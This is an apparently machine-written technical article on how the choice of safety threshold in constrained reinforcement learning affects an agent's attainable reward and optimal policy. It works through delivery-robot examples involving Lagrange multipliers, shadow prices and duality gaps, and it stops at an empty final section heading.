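# How the choice of safety threshold changes the behaviour of constrained agents

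## What a safety threshold is and what it asks of an agent

A safety threshold is a number that caps how much measured harm an artificial agent may cause while doing its job. The designer of a warehouse robot might allow a set number of near-collisions per shift, and the designer of a network controller might allow a set share of late packets. The agent tries to earn as much reward as it can without exceeding the cap. Such thresholds are used mostly in safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error but must avoid certain outcomes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual mathematical framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

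A designer has to choose the safety threshold and can change it later. Changing it may affect the agent's behaviour a lot or hardly at all, and the designer would like to know which before training the agent again. Stating this problem precisely takes about a dozen terms, most of which can be explained with one small example.

### A delivery robot with two routes

A robot that carries parcels around a university campus is an example of an agent. At each moment it is in some state (its position, its load, the people nearby) and chooses an action, such as turning or slowing down. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may include some randomness. Each delivered parcel earns a reward of 1. The return is the total reward over an episode, which here is one working day. Because the return varies from day to day, researchers usually average it over many episodes.

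The designer keeps a second score, called the cost, separate from the reward. It counts unsafe events or exposure to hazard. Here, it goes up by one every time the robot passes within half a metre of a pedestrian.

Suppose the robot knows two routes. Through the crowded plaza, it brings in 90 parcels a day with 12 close passes. On the path round the back, it brings in 70 parcels with 5. These figures come from an exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An agent that learns from reward alone will take the plaza every day. If the designer sets a threshold of 8 close passes a day, the robot has to use the back path at least some of the time.

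### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost for each step and a threshold d. Write π for a policy, R(π) for its expected return and C(π) for its expected total cost over an episode. The agent's problem is then:

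maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

Where a designer worries about several harms, each gets its own cost and its own threshold, and an acceptable policy respects them all.

An expected budget limits only the average, so a robot that averages 8 close passes a day may still have a day with 30. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, warns that such a budget does not guarantee safety on any individual run. Some designers therefore cap the probability of a bad episode, the average cost over the worst episodes, or the cost of each step.

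The limit a threshold sets also depends on how costs are added up. Many papers use discounting, which multiplies the cost of an event by a factor slightly below 1 for every step before it happens. With a factor of 0.99, a close pass 100 steps into the day counts as 0.37 of a close pass. The same d therefore permits more actual events with discounting than without it, so a threshold of 8 may mean quite different limits in two papers.

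A policy is feasible if it meets the threshold, and a threshold is feasible if at least one policy can meet it. If the robot must take one of the two routes, a threshold of 3 is infeasible. If it may also stay parked, every threshold down to zero becomes feasible, but at zero the robot delivers nothing, so feasibility doesn't guarantee that the robot can do useful work.

A threshold is binding if it changes the best policy, and slack if it does not. For the robot, 8 is binding and 15 is slack. A threshold of exactly 12 is also slack. The plaza route uses the whole allowance, but the robot would have taken it anyway. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives a similar small problem, in which the solution lies exactly on a limit that has no influence on it. A designer who finds that the measured cost equals the threshold therefore cannot conclude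 that the threshold is limiting the cost.

### The frontier and the shadow price

The return-cost frontier is the curve of the best attainable return at each level of cost. The robot can reach points between its two routes by mixing them. If it takes the plaza on three days out of seven, chosen at random, it averages 8 close passes and about 78.6 parcels, more than the 70 parcels of the back path alone.

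The shadow price is the extra return the agent gains for each unit the designer loosens the threshold. When the threshold is between 5 and 12 close passes, the robot's shadow price is 20/7, or about 2.9 parcels per close pass. Above 12 it is zero, because the robot doesn't use the extra allowance. Lee points out that if an engineer measures the objective in dollars and the limit in kilowatts, the shadow price is in dollars per kilowatt.

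A shadow price is only reliable for small changes in the limit. Lee gives the example of minimising (x − 2)² with x at most 1. The best choice is x = 1, where the shadow price is 2. Raising the limit by 0.01 lowers the minimum by about 0.02, which matches the shadow price. Raising it by 1 lowers the minimum by only 1, rather than 2, because the gains shrink as x approaches 2. In a CMDP, how quickly the gains shrink depends on the shape of the frontier.

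### What the Lagrange multiplier does

Most practical training methods turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by putting a price on cost. The expression they work with is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The term in brackets is the excess of cost over the threshold. The non-negative number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, also called the dual variable. It sets how much is subtracted from the policy's return for each unit of excess. Kushwaha and colleagues show that, for any fixed λ, the best policy is the one that maximises return when the reward at every step is the ordinary reward minus λ times the cost.

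Training then alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ. The learning algorithm raises λ if the measured cost exceeds d and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is below d. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

At λ = 1, the plaza is worth 90 − 12 = 78 to the robot and the back path 70 − 5 = 65, so it takes the plaza. Its cost of 12 exceeds the threshold of 8, so λ rises. At λ = 4, the plaza is worth 42 and the back path 50, so the robot takes the back path, its cost drops to 5, and λ falls again. The two routes are worth the same at λ = 20/7, which is also the shadow price. In well-behaved problems the right multiplier equals the shadow price, so a training run that converges also yields an estimate of how much reward a slightly looser threshold would add per extra unit of cost allowed. When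 the threshold is slack, λ falls to zero and the agent behaves as though it had no limit.

### Thresholds and fixed penalties

A designer could instead choose a value of λ by hand and keep it fixed. This is a fixed penalty, an older and simpler method in which the agent might lose 100 points for a collision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the agent may still accept the collision if it expects to earn more than 100 points by doing so.

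Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for thresholds in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. Their central argument is that a designer can't work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing useful if it is too severe. They added that a fixed penalty doesn't provide for safety during training, even if it eventually produces a safe agent.

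The delivery robot is an extreme instance of the first point. It goes through the plaza every day if the penalty is below 20/7 and round the back every day if the penalty is higher. No penalty reliably produces 8 close passes, because at exactly 20/7 the robot is indifferent between the routes and has no reason to mix them in the right proportion. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, argues in general that under a fixed penalty at least one of the best policies involves no randomness, whereas a CMDP may have no good solution without it. *ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on training algorithms, uses the term "the scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that a fixed penalty can always replace a constraint, and notes an exception for thresholds near the extremes of what is attainable.

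With hundreds of possible routes instead of two, a penalty could bring the robot closer to 8, but the designer would still have to find that penalty by trial and error. In one example from Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a designer wants a neural network in which at least half of the parameters are zero, and needs seven full training runs to find a penalty that gives roughly that result. In another, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75 per cent or higher. A Lagrangian method hit the target at 15 of 20 settings of its tuning parameter, the step size for λ. The comparison slightly favours the Lagrangian method because, as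 Ramirez and colleagues concede, a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. These are also classifiers rather than agents, though the difficulty has the same source.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that anyone can check a stated threshold against the measured cost and see when someone relaxes it. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

Ray and colleagues also argued that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that beyond some point, reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The threshold marks that point. They offered this as a general observation, without measurements, and it seems to fit some harms much better than others. Once a motor is safely below the temperature that damages it, cooling it further gains little. But each close pass to a pedestrian that the agent avoids plausibly removes about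 the same amount of risk, and no particular count stands out as safe enough. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the more natural choice for a quantity without a clear threshold.

An older objection to both thresholds and penalties is that someone still has to write the cost function, and if it omits a serious harm, the agent will commit that harm while staying under the limit. Ray and colleagues replied that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjectured that a prohibition such as "do not physically strike a human" would carry over between tasks more easily than a reward would.

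The case for thresholds over penalties is fairly strong when a designer knows what level of harm is acceptable, but it doesn't help the designer find that level. Ray and colleagues describe the threshold as "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that people fix before training, and designers who use Safety Gym must choose the value themselves. In their own experiments they used 25 throughout, which allows an average of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Averaged over 18 tasks, one standard learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier earned 24 per cent of the return that the same algorithm earned without a constraint. Because they never varied the threshold, their results show that one can greatly reduce return, but not how much a threshold of 20 or 40 would have reduced it.

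### Evidence on moving the threshold

Mathematical theory can establish what the best policy does at each threshold d and how fast the best return changes as d changes. A real training run may end with a different policy, and researchers can use simulation to check for this. They can train the same agent at several thresholds while keeping everything else fixed, repeat each run from several random starting points, or seeds, and see whether the measured cost ends up close to d. Harm in these experiments is usually measured as a simple count of events in an artificial world.

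Experiments on language models deal with harms closer to those that worry the public, such as dangerous advice. A second model typically scores each answer for harm, so the experiments show how scored harm responds to the threshold, which reflects actual harm only as far as the scores are accurate. Records from deployed systems cover real people and real damage, but an operator who changes a threshold may well change the software or the operating area at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what effect the threshold had. Accounts of how designers chose their thresholds can show whether anyone estimated the effect of a different number before choosing, and on what basis.

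## How the best attainable reward depends on the threshold

Let V(d) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve while keeping its expected cost at or below d. The graph of V is the return-cost frontier. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of straight segments and never falls or becomes steeper as d grows. These properties follow from rewriting the problem as a linear program, in which the quantity to maximise and the quantities to constrain are all weighted sums of the unknowns. They determine how much a designer can infer about one threshold from results at another.

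### The constrained problem as a linear program

Return and cost depend on a policy in a complicated way. A robot that changes its behaviour at one junction also changes how often it reaches all the others, so the effects of two changes don't simply add up. The way round this is to describe a policy by how often it ends up using each action in each state. This description is the policy's occupancy measure. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define it as

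ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

where γ is the discount factor and t counts steps from 1. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

Expected return is then Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) and expected cost is Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a), where r(s, a) and c(s, a) are the reward and cost of taking action a in state s. Both are per-step averages, so the threshold has to be on the same scale. Dividing by 1 − γ converts them to discounted totals.

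Not every set of shares is possible, because an agent can spend time in a state only if it starts there or arrives from somewhere. For every state s, the shares must satisfy a balance condition:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) σ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here σ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The last sum runs over all states and actions. The agent's problem becomes:

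maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, the balance condition for every state, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0

Zadorojniy and Shwartz justify this with a theorem from Altman's book. A set of shares satisfies the balance conditions if and only if some policy produces it. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total share of state s gives the probability that this policy chooses a in s.

The threshold d appears only on the right-hand side of the cost limit, so changing it doesn't affect the rewards, the costs or the balance conditions. Geometrically, the possible occupancy measures form a fixed solid with flat faces, and changing d slides the plane that cuts off the measures exceeding the cost limit.

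*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) uses long-run averages instead of discounted sums and includes an example small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, which we can call idle and working. Each working step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a working agent becomes idle with probability 0.5. An idle agent can try a gentle start, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or a hard start, which succeeds with probability 0.75 (an illustrative value, since the paper leaves this number open). An agent that always starts gently works 50 per cent of the time, and one that always starts hard works 60 per cent.

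For a threshold of 0.55, the linear program gives a share of 0.25 for idling with a gentle start, 0.2 for idling with a hard start, and 0.55 for working. These shares lie exactly halfway between those of the two pure policies, but the policy that produces them chooses the hard start with probability 0.2/0.45, or about 44 per cent. An agent that chose it half the time would work 55.6 per cent of the time and exceed the limit, because cost is linear in the shares but not in the policy's probabilities.

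### The shape of the frontier

V cannot fall as d grows, because a policy that respects one threshold also respects every looser one.

V is also concave, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. To see why, take the best occupancy measure at threshold d₁ and the best one at d₂, and mix them in proportions μ and 1 − μ. The mixture satisfies the balance conditions, since these are linear, so some policy produces it. That policy costs at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂ and earns μV(d₁) + (1 − μ)V(d₂). The best policy at the intermediate threshold earns at least as much, so

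V(μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂) ≥ μV(d₁) + (1 − μ)V(d₂)

Each additional unit of permitted cost raises the best attainable return by no more than the previous unit did. This assumes only that the agent can mix policies, so it holds even when the available actions differ sharply from one another.

The straight segments follow from another theorem that Zadorojniy and Shwartz take from Altman. Every occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Plotting each deterministic policy's cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical gives a finite set of points, whose weighted averages fill a polygon. V follows the polygon's upper edge to its highest point and is flat from there. A task with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. Most of them lie inside the polygon,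 but enough may lie on its edge for the frontier of a realistic task to look like a smooth curve.

### Three routes, worked in full

Suppose a delivery robot chooses among three routes at the start of each day. The careful route has a return of 2 and a cost of 0, the ordinary route a return of 8 and a cost of 10, and the fast route a return of 10 and a cost of 30. If the robot chooses them with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃, the linear program is:

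maximise 2x₁ + 8x₂ + 10x₃

subject to 10x₂ + 30x₃ ≤ d, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, and no x negative

At d = 0 the robot can only take the careful route. As d grows, it can spend the allowance on replacing careful days with ordinary ones, which yields (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 of return per unit of cost, or with fast ones, which yields (10 − 2)/30, or about 0.27. It does better with ordinary days until they fill the whole schedule, at d = 10. After that it can only replace ordinary days with fast ones, at (10 − 8)/20 = 0.1 per unit. At d = 30 every day is a fast day and further allowance is useless. So

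V(d) = 2 + 0.6d for d from 0 to 10

V(d) = 8 + 0.1(d − 10) for d from 10 to 30

V(d) = 10 for d above 30

| Threshold d | Best mix of routes | V(d) | Valid multipliers λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | careful | 2 | 0.6 or more |
| 5 | half careful, half ordinary | 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | ordinary | 8 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 20 | half ordinary, half fast | 9 | 0.1 |
| 30 | fast | 10 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 40 | fast | 10 | 0 |

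The last column comes from the problem in which the robot maximises return minus λ times cost. The careful route then scores 2, the ordinary route 8 − 10λ and the fast route 10 − 30λ. The ordinary route beats the careful one when λ is below 0.6 and the fast one when λ is above 0.1. At d = 10, the robot should take the ordinary route every day, and any λ between 0.1 and 0.6 makes it do so.

The shadow price has no single value at such a kink. At d = 10, one more unit of allowance adds 0.1 to the return, and one unit less removes 0.6. A training run at this threshold might settle on λ = 0.35, which is three and a half times the gain from loosening and just over half the loss from tightening. Gao (2019), in *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem*, studied the same problem in electricity pricing, where economists want to model customers' benefits with piecewise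 linear curves. Gao proved that every valid multiplier at a kink is an upper bound on the gain from loosening, and advised using the smallest. In the route example, the smallest valid multiplier is 0.1, which equals the gain from loosening, and the largest is 0.6, which equals the loss from tightening. A training run that reports a single number doesn't reveal either end of this range.

### What one multiplier can forecast

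The multiplier's link to the slope takes only a few lines to derive. Let g(λ) be the largest value of R(π) − λC(π) over all policies, with no threshold imposed. Take any policy that respects some threshold d′. Since d′ − C(π) is not negative, adding λ(d′ − C(π)) to its return cannot lower it:

R(π) ≤ R(π) + λ(d′ − C(π)) ≤ g(λ) + λd′

This is true of the best such policy too, so V(d′) ≤ g(λ) + λd′ for every λ ≥ 0. If λ is a valid multiplier at the current threshold d, the two sides are equal there: V(d) = g(λ) + λd. Linear programs that have a solution always possess such a λ. Subtracting the equality from the inequality gives

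V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ(d′ − d) for every d′

The right-hand side is a straight line through the current point with slope λ, and the frontier never rises above it. If the frontier has no kink at d, the line must have the same slope as the frontier there to stay on or above it, so λ equals the slope of V at d, which is the shadow price.

By the same inequality, raising the threshold increases the return by at most λ times the change, and lowering it reduces the return by at least λ times the change. A designer who extrapolates from the multiplier at the current threshold will therefore overestimate the gain from loosening and underestimate the loss from tightening, unless both thresholds lie on the same straight segment of the return curve, where the estimate is exact.

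In the route example, an agent trained at d = 5 earns 5 with λ = 0.6. Extrapolating linearly to d = 20 predicts a reward of 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 14, which is more than the 10 the agent could earn with no threshold. The actual reward is 9, so the gain is 4 rather than the predicted 9. An agent trained at d = 20 earns 9 with λ = 0.1. Extrapolating from there to d = 5 predicts a loss of 1.5, but the actual loss is 4.

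A low multiplier is therefore more informative than a high one to a designer considering a looser threshold. At d = 20, where λ = 0.1, doubling the threshold to 40 can add at most 2 to the best return (it adds 1). At d = 5, where λ = 0.6, the next fifteen units could add anything from almost nothing to 9. For a designer who wants to tighten a threshold, the multiplier gives only the minimum loss, which is zero if the threshold is slack. The agent's measured cost helps a little in that case, because the designer can lower the threshold to that cost without reducing the agent's return.

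Results from two trained agents narrow the range considerably. If a designer has results at d = 5 and d = 20, concavity implies that V(12) is at least as high as the straight line between those two points, which is about 6.9 at d = 12. V(12) is also no higher than either of the two sloping lines, which are 9.2 and 8.2 there. It must therefore lie between 6.9 and 8.2, and the true value is 8.2. The robot can achieve the lower figure on average without further training by choosing one of the two trained policies at random each morning, with probability 7/15 for the d = 20 policy and 8/15 for the d = 5 policy. The guarantees are weaker outside the range the designer has tried. Above d = 20, for instance, the return is at least 9, but the best available upper bound is still a line with slope 0.1.

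When there are several thresholds, each has its own multiplier, and the forecast is the sum of one term for each threshold that changes. Zadorojniy and Shwartz note that deleting a limit that isn't binding doesn't affect the solution, but this holds only while the other limits stay fixed. If the robot also has an energy limit that the ordinary route never reaches, that limit's multiplier is zero. Loosening the limit on close passes may let the robot take the fast route, and the energy limit may then become binding.

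### The price of a safety margin

Designers often train an agent at a stricter threshold than the one that must hold in use, because their estimates of cost are uncertain. If the required threshold is d and the margin is Δ, the price of the margin is V(d) − V(d − Δ). Applying the inequality from each end gives

λ(d) × Δ ≤ V(d) − V(d − Δ) ≤ λ(d − Δ) × Δ

where λ(d) is a valid multiplier at the required threshold and λ(d − Δ) one at the stricter threshold. In the route example with d = 12 and Δ = 4, the lower bound is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the upper bound is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The actual price is 8.2 − 6.8 = 1.4.

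A cautious designer cares about the upper bound, and it uses the multiplier at a threshold where nobody may have trained yet. Theorists get around this by bounding the multiplier in advance. They assume that some known policy π₀ keeps its cost below the stricter threshold with room to spare, by an amount η. Write d₀ for the stricter threshold and λ for a valid multiplier there. The value V(d₀) equals the maximum of R(π) + λ(d₀ − C(π)) over all policies, so it is at least what π₀ achieves:

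V(d₀) ≥ R(π₀) + λη, and therefore λ ≤ (V(d₀) − R(π₀)) / η

If the multiplier λ were any higher, the agent would do better in the Lagrangian problem by switching to π₀, which adds λ to the objective for every unit its cost falls below the threshold.

Singh (2021), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs*, uses a cruder form that doesn't require knowing V. It replaces the numerator with the gap between the largest and smallest possible reward, so the margin reduces the best attainable reward by at most Δ times that gap divided by η. At a stricter threshold of 8, the robot's careful route has a slack of 8 and returns range from 2 to 10. Singh's form therefore bounds λ by 8/8 = 1 and the lost reward by 4. The sharper form, with the true V(8) = 6.8, bounds λ by (6.8 − 2)/8 = 0.6, which is its exact value.

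### Near the edge of feasibility

The bound on λ has the slack η in its denominator, so it becomes useless as the threshold approaches the lowest cost any policy can achieve. At d = 1, the careful route has a slack of only 1 and the crude bound is 8, although the true multiplier is still 0.6. At d = 0, there is no slack. Any λ of 0.6 or more makes the careful route the best choice, so the valid multipliers have no upper limit.

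The crude bound looks too high in this example, but adding a fourth route with a return of 7 and a cost of 0.5 nearly justifies it. The frontier then rises from 2 to 7 as the cost goes from 0 to 0.5, a slope of 10. A margin of 0.1 lowers the best attainable return by 1 at d = 0.5, compared with 0.01 at d = 20. The crude bound at d = 0.5 is 16, not far above the slope of 10. Someone who knows only the slack and the range of returns can't tell which case applies.

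This steepness also determines how much data an agent needs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) analyses an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities by drawing N samples from a simulator for every state-action pair. The algorithm must find a policy whose return is within ε of the best. The paper compares a relaxed version of the task, in which the policy may exceed the threshold by up to ε, with a strict version, in which the policy may not exceed the threshold at all.

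In the strict version the algorithm trains with a margin Δ that covers its estimation error. The resulting loss of return includes a term 2Δλ. The factor of 2 arises because the same error can make the truly best policy look too costly by up to Δ, so the comparison spans twice the margin. Vaswani and colleagues bound the multiplier by

λ ≤ 2(1 + ω) / (ζ(1 − γ))

where ζ is the slack of the safest policy and ω is a small random addition to the rewards that their proof requires. Since rewards are at most 1 per step, 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return, and the bound again has the form of a range of returns divided by slack. The 2 in the numerator allows for the margin and the estimation error to use up half of the slack.

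To keep the loss below ε, the margin can be at most of the order of ε/λ, which is ε(1 − γ)ζ when λ is as large as the bound permits. The estimation error must be no larger than that margin, and it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(N(1 − γ)³), where N is the amount of data. The strict version therefore needs N to be of the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²). The relaxed version needs only 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), the same as a task with no threshold. With γ = 0.99, ζ can be at most 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the strict version then needs about 4 times as much data as the relaxed one when ζ is 50, and about 400 times as much when ζ is 5.

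Vaswani and colleagues also construct a family of tasks on which no algorithm can do substantially better, so the dependence on ζ isn't specific to their method. This is a worst-case result, though. In the original three-route example, the slope stays at 0.6 all the way to the edge, so a designer who knew that in advance could use a wider margin and fewer samples.

Two other papers find the same pattern in different settings. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) also trains against tightened limits and bounds the sum of the multipliers by 2 divided by the slack. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces discounting with long-run averages and finds that strict compliance again multiplies the data requirement by 1/ζ². It sets the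 margin at εζ/32 and shows that λ is at most 3/ζ. With estimation errors added to the margin, tightening accounts for at most 14 per cent of the total permitted loss ε. That limit does not depend on the slack, because the margin shrinks in proportion to it, so a smaller slack increases the data required rather than the return lost.

### When the finite program no longer applies

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so its problem has infinitely many states and the finite linear program does not apply directly. The forecasts above relied on some λ satisfying V(d) = g(λ) + λd. In general, the smallest value of g(λ) + λd over all λ ≥ 0 is only guaranteed to be at least V(d). The difference is called the duality gap.

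Forbidding the delivery robot to mix routes creates a gap. At d = 5 it must take the careful route every day and earn 2, while the smallest value of g(λ) + λd is still 5, so the gap is 3. The best return is now 2 for thresholds below 10, 8 from 10 up to 30, and 10 from there on. Raising the threshold from 9 to 10 adds 6 to the return, ten times what the multiplier of 0.6 implies, and raising it from 11 to 29 adds nothing. The multiplier λ can therefore understate the gain from loosening the threshold, which it could not do when mixing was allowed. A designer who requires a deterministic agent should expect such jumps, although they may be small in a task with very many deterministic policies.

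*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for a broad class of CMDPs with continuous states and actions and discounted returns. The proof requires that rewards and costs are bounded, that at least one policy meets every threshold with room to spare (Slater's condition), and that the agent can use any probability distribution over actions in each state. Its main step extends the mixing argument for concavity from finite sums to integrals. Occupancy measures can still be averaged, so V is still concave, and by a standard result in optimisation, concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero gap.

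The result surprised some researchers because return and cost are not concave functions of the policy, and non-concave problems often have duality gaps. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers this lack of concavity as a possible cause of the difficulties in constrained learning, but rules it out because of the theorem.

A zero duality gap concerns only the best return, so the warning in *ReLOAD* about replacing constraints with fixed penalties still applies. Paternain and colleagues call the constrained and penalised problems equivalent in the sense that both trace out the same frontier.

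In practice the agent's policy is usually a neural network with a limited number of parameters, so it can't represent every distribution over actions. Paternain and colleagues extend the theorem to networks that can come within ε of any policy, where ε measures the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step and there is one threshold, the value of the priced problem falls short of the true optimum by at most

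(1 + λ) × ε / (1 − γ)

where λ is the multiplier of a problem tightened by ε/(1 − γ). They conclude that "there is almost no price to pay" for using such a network. That depends on the multiplier. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.5 when λ is 4, which is negligible against returns of up to 100. When λ is 200 the bound is about 20. If no policy can meet the tightened threshold, λ is infinite and the bound gives no information.

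In a test of the theory, an agent on a simulated grid had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. The gap effectively vanished when the penalised problem was solved exactly at every step, and shrank more slowly with an approximate learning method. It widened when the agent had to treat groups of neighbouring squares as one, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

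Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in the literature don't meet their condition. These networks typically output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, so they can't split their choices between two quite different actions in the same state. The three-route robot would need to do this at every threshold between 0 and 10 and between 10 and 30. With such a network, a designer has no general guarantee that the frontier is concave or that the multiplier puts an upper limit on the reward gained by loosening the threshold.

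## How the best policy changes when the threshold moves

Because the frontier is concave, the best attainable return changes continuously as a designer loosens or tightens a feasible threshold. The agent's behaviour may still change abruptly, because two policies with nearly the same return and cost can take quite different actions.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz measure how far apart two policies are by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each action in each state. They call a policy robust if, after a small change in the threshold, a small change in the policy is enough to make it the best one under the new threshold. Return and cost always vary continuously with the policy, but the best policy can jump when the threshold changes slightly, so robustness needs extra conditions.

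### Re-weighting the actions already in use

The best policy changes gradually with the threshold for the robot with three routes (careful, with return 2 and cost 0; ordinary, with return 8 and cost 10; fast, with return 10 and cost 30). At d = 5 it takes the ordinary route with probability 0.5 and the careful route otherwise. At d = 6 it still uses the same two routes, but the probability of the ordinary route rises to 0.6 and the return rises from 5 to 5.6.

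Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that if you start with a policy that is optimal at some threshold and change its action probabilities without adding any action it never used, the new policy is optimal for the threshold equal to its own cost. A designer can therefore adjust the probabilities and measure the resulting cost without solving the whole problem again.

They derive this from the optimality conditions of the linear program, but the Lagrange multiplier gives a shorter argument. Let λ be a valid multiplier at the original threshold. The original policy then maximises R − λC, and every action it uses in the states it visits must be among the best at that price. The re-weighted policy π′ uses only those actions and reaches no new states, so it also attains the maximum, g(λ). Any policy π that costs no more than π′ satisfies

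R(π) ≤ g(λ) + λC(π) ≤ g(λ) + λC(π′) = R(π′)

so none of them earns more than π′. If the task has other limits that were slack, π′ must still respect those too.

Adding an action that the policy did not previously use can break the guarantee, even if the action is used very rarely. At d = 10 the robot takes the ordinary route every day. If it switches to the careful route on 1 per cent of days and the fast route on another 1 per cent, its cost is 10.1 and its return is 7.96, which is less than the 8.01 earned by the best policy at a threshold of 10.1.

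### One probability at a time

With a single threshold, some optimal policy chooses one fixed action in every state except at most one, where it randomises between two actions. This is another theorem from Altman's book. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than independent equations. Each state the agent visits contributes one balance equation and needs at least one positive unknown. A binding limit adds one more equation, so at most one state can have a second action.

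Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had reached a similar result for long-run averages. They found that the best policy is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies, in which the agent tosses a biased coin at every step to choose between them. In a note added in proof, they reported that the agent needs to randomise in only one state.

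Zadorojniy and Shwartz combine the count with their re-weighting theorem. Let q be the probability of choosing one of the two actions in the randomising state. As q goes from 0 to 1 with everything else fixed, the cost moves continuously through an interval, and for every threshold in that interval some value of q gives an optimal policy. A robot with a thousand junctions on its map could adapt to a new threshold in that interval by changing how often it turns left at one of them.

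The three-route robot chooses once a day, so q rises in proportion to d. For an agent that faces the same choice repeatedly, the relationship between q and d is curved. The idle-or-working agent's threshold caps the share of time it works, and its probability of a hard start must be q = 4(d − 0.5)/(1 − d). Raising d from 0.50 to 0.51 raises q from 0 to 8 per cent, while raising d from 0.59 to 0.60 raises q from 88 to 100 per cent.

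When the threshold is loosened, the agent changes its choice in one place, so the people near that place may bear most of the extra harm. Sometimes another policy with the same return and cost spreads the harm more widely, but the constrained problem gives no reason to choose it.

### Corners and rarely visited states

As the threshold d rises past 10, the robot stops mixing the careful and ordinary routes and starts mixing the ordinary and fast ones. The probabilities change continuously, so the robot takes the fast route on only 0.5 per cent of days at d = 10.1 and on 5 per cent at d = 11. But a designer who has only watched the robot at thresholds below 10 has never seen it take the fast route.

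Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the deterministic policies at neighbouring corners of such a frontier differ in a single state. As the threshold loosens, the agent therefore switches actions in one state at a time. Their algorithm solves an ordinary, unconstrained problem only once, then traces the whole frontier by comparing, at each corner, only policies that differ from the current one in one state.

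They assume that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. Without that assumption, a small change in the threshold can change the best policy abruptly. Suppose the careful and fast routes leave the main path at the same turn and separate later at a junction. At d = 9.9, the robot turns off on 1 per cent of days and always takes the careful branch at the junction. At d = 10.1, it turns off on 0.5 per cent of days and always takes the fast branch. The rule at the junction reverses, although the best return rises only from 7.94 to 8.01. The same reversal happens between any threshold just below 10 and any threshold just above it, however close they are. At exactly 10, the robot never reaches the junction, so any rule at the junction is optimal.

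Now suppose the robot starts at the junction on a random 1 per cent of days. The jump becomes a steep but continuous change. As the threshold increases from 9.9 to 10.2, the probability that the robot takes the fast branch at the junction rises from 0 to 1, and nothing else in the policy changes.

An expected cost weights each state by how often the agent visits it, so the agent can completely change its behaviour in a rare state while using very little of the allowed cost. A small change in the threshold can therefore affect behaviour most in situations that routine tests seldom include.

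### Several thresholds at once

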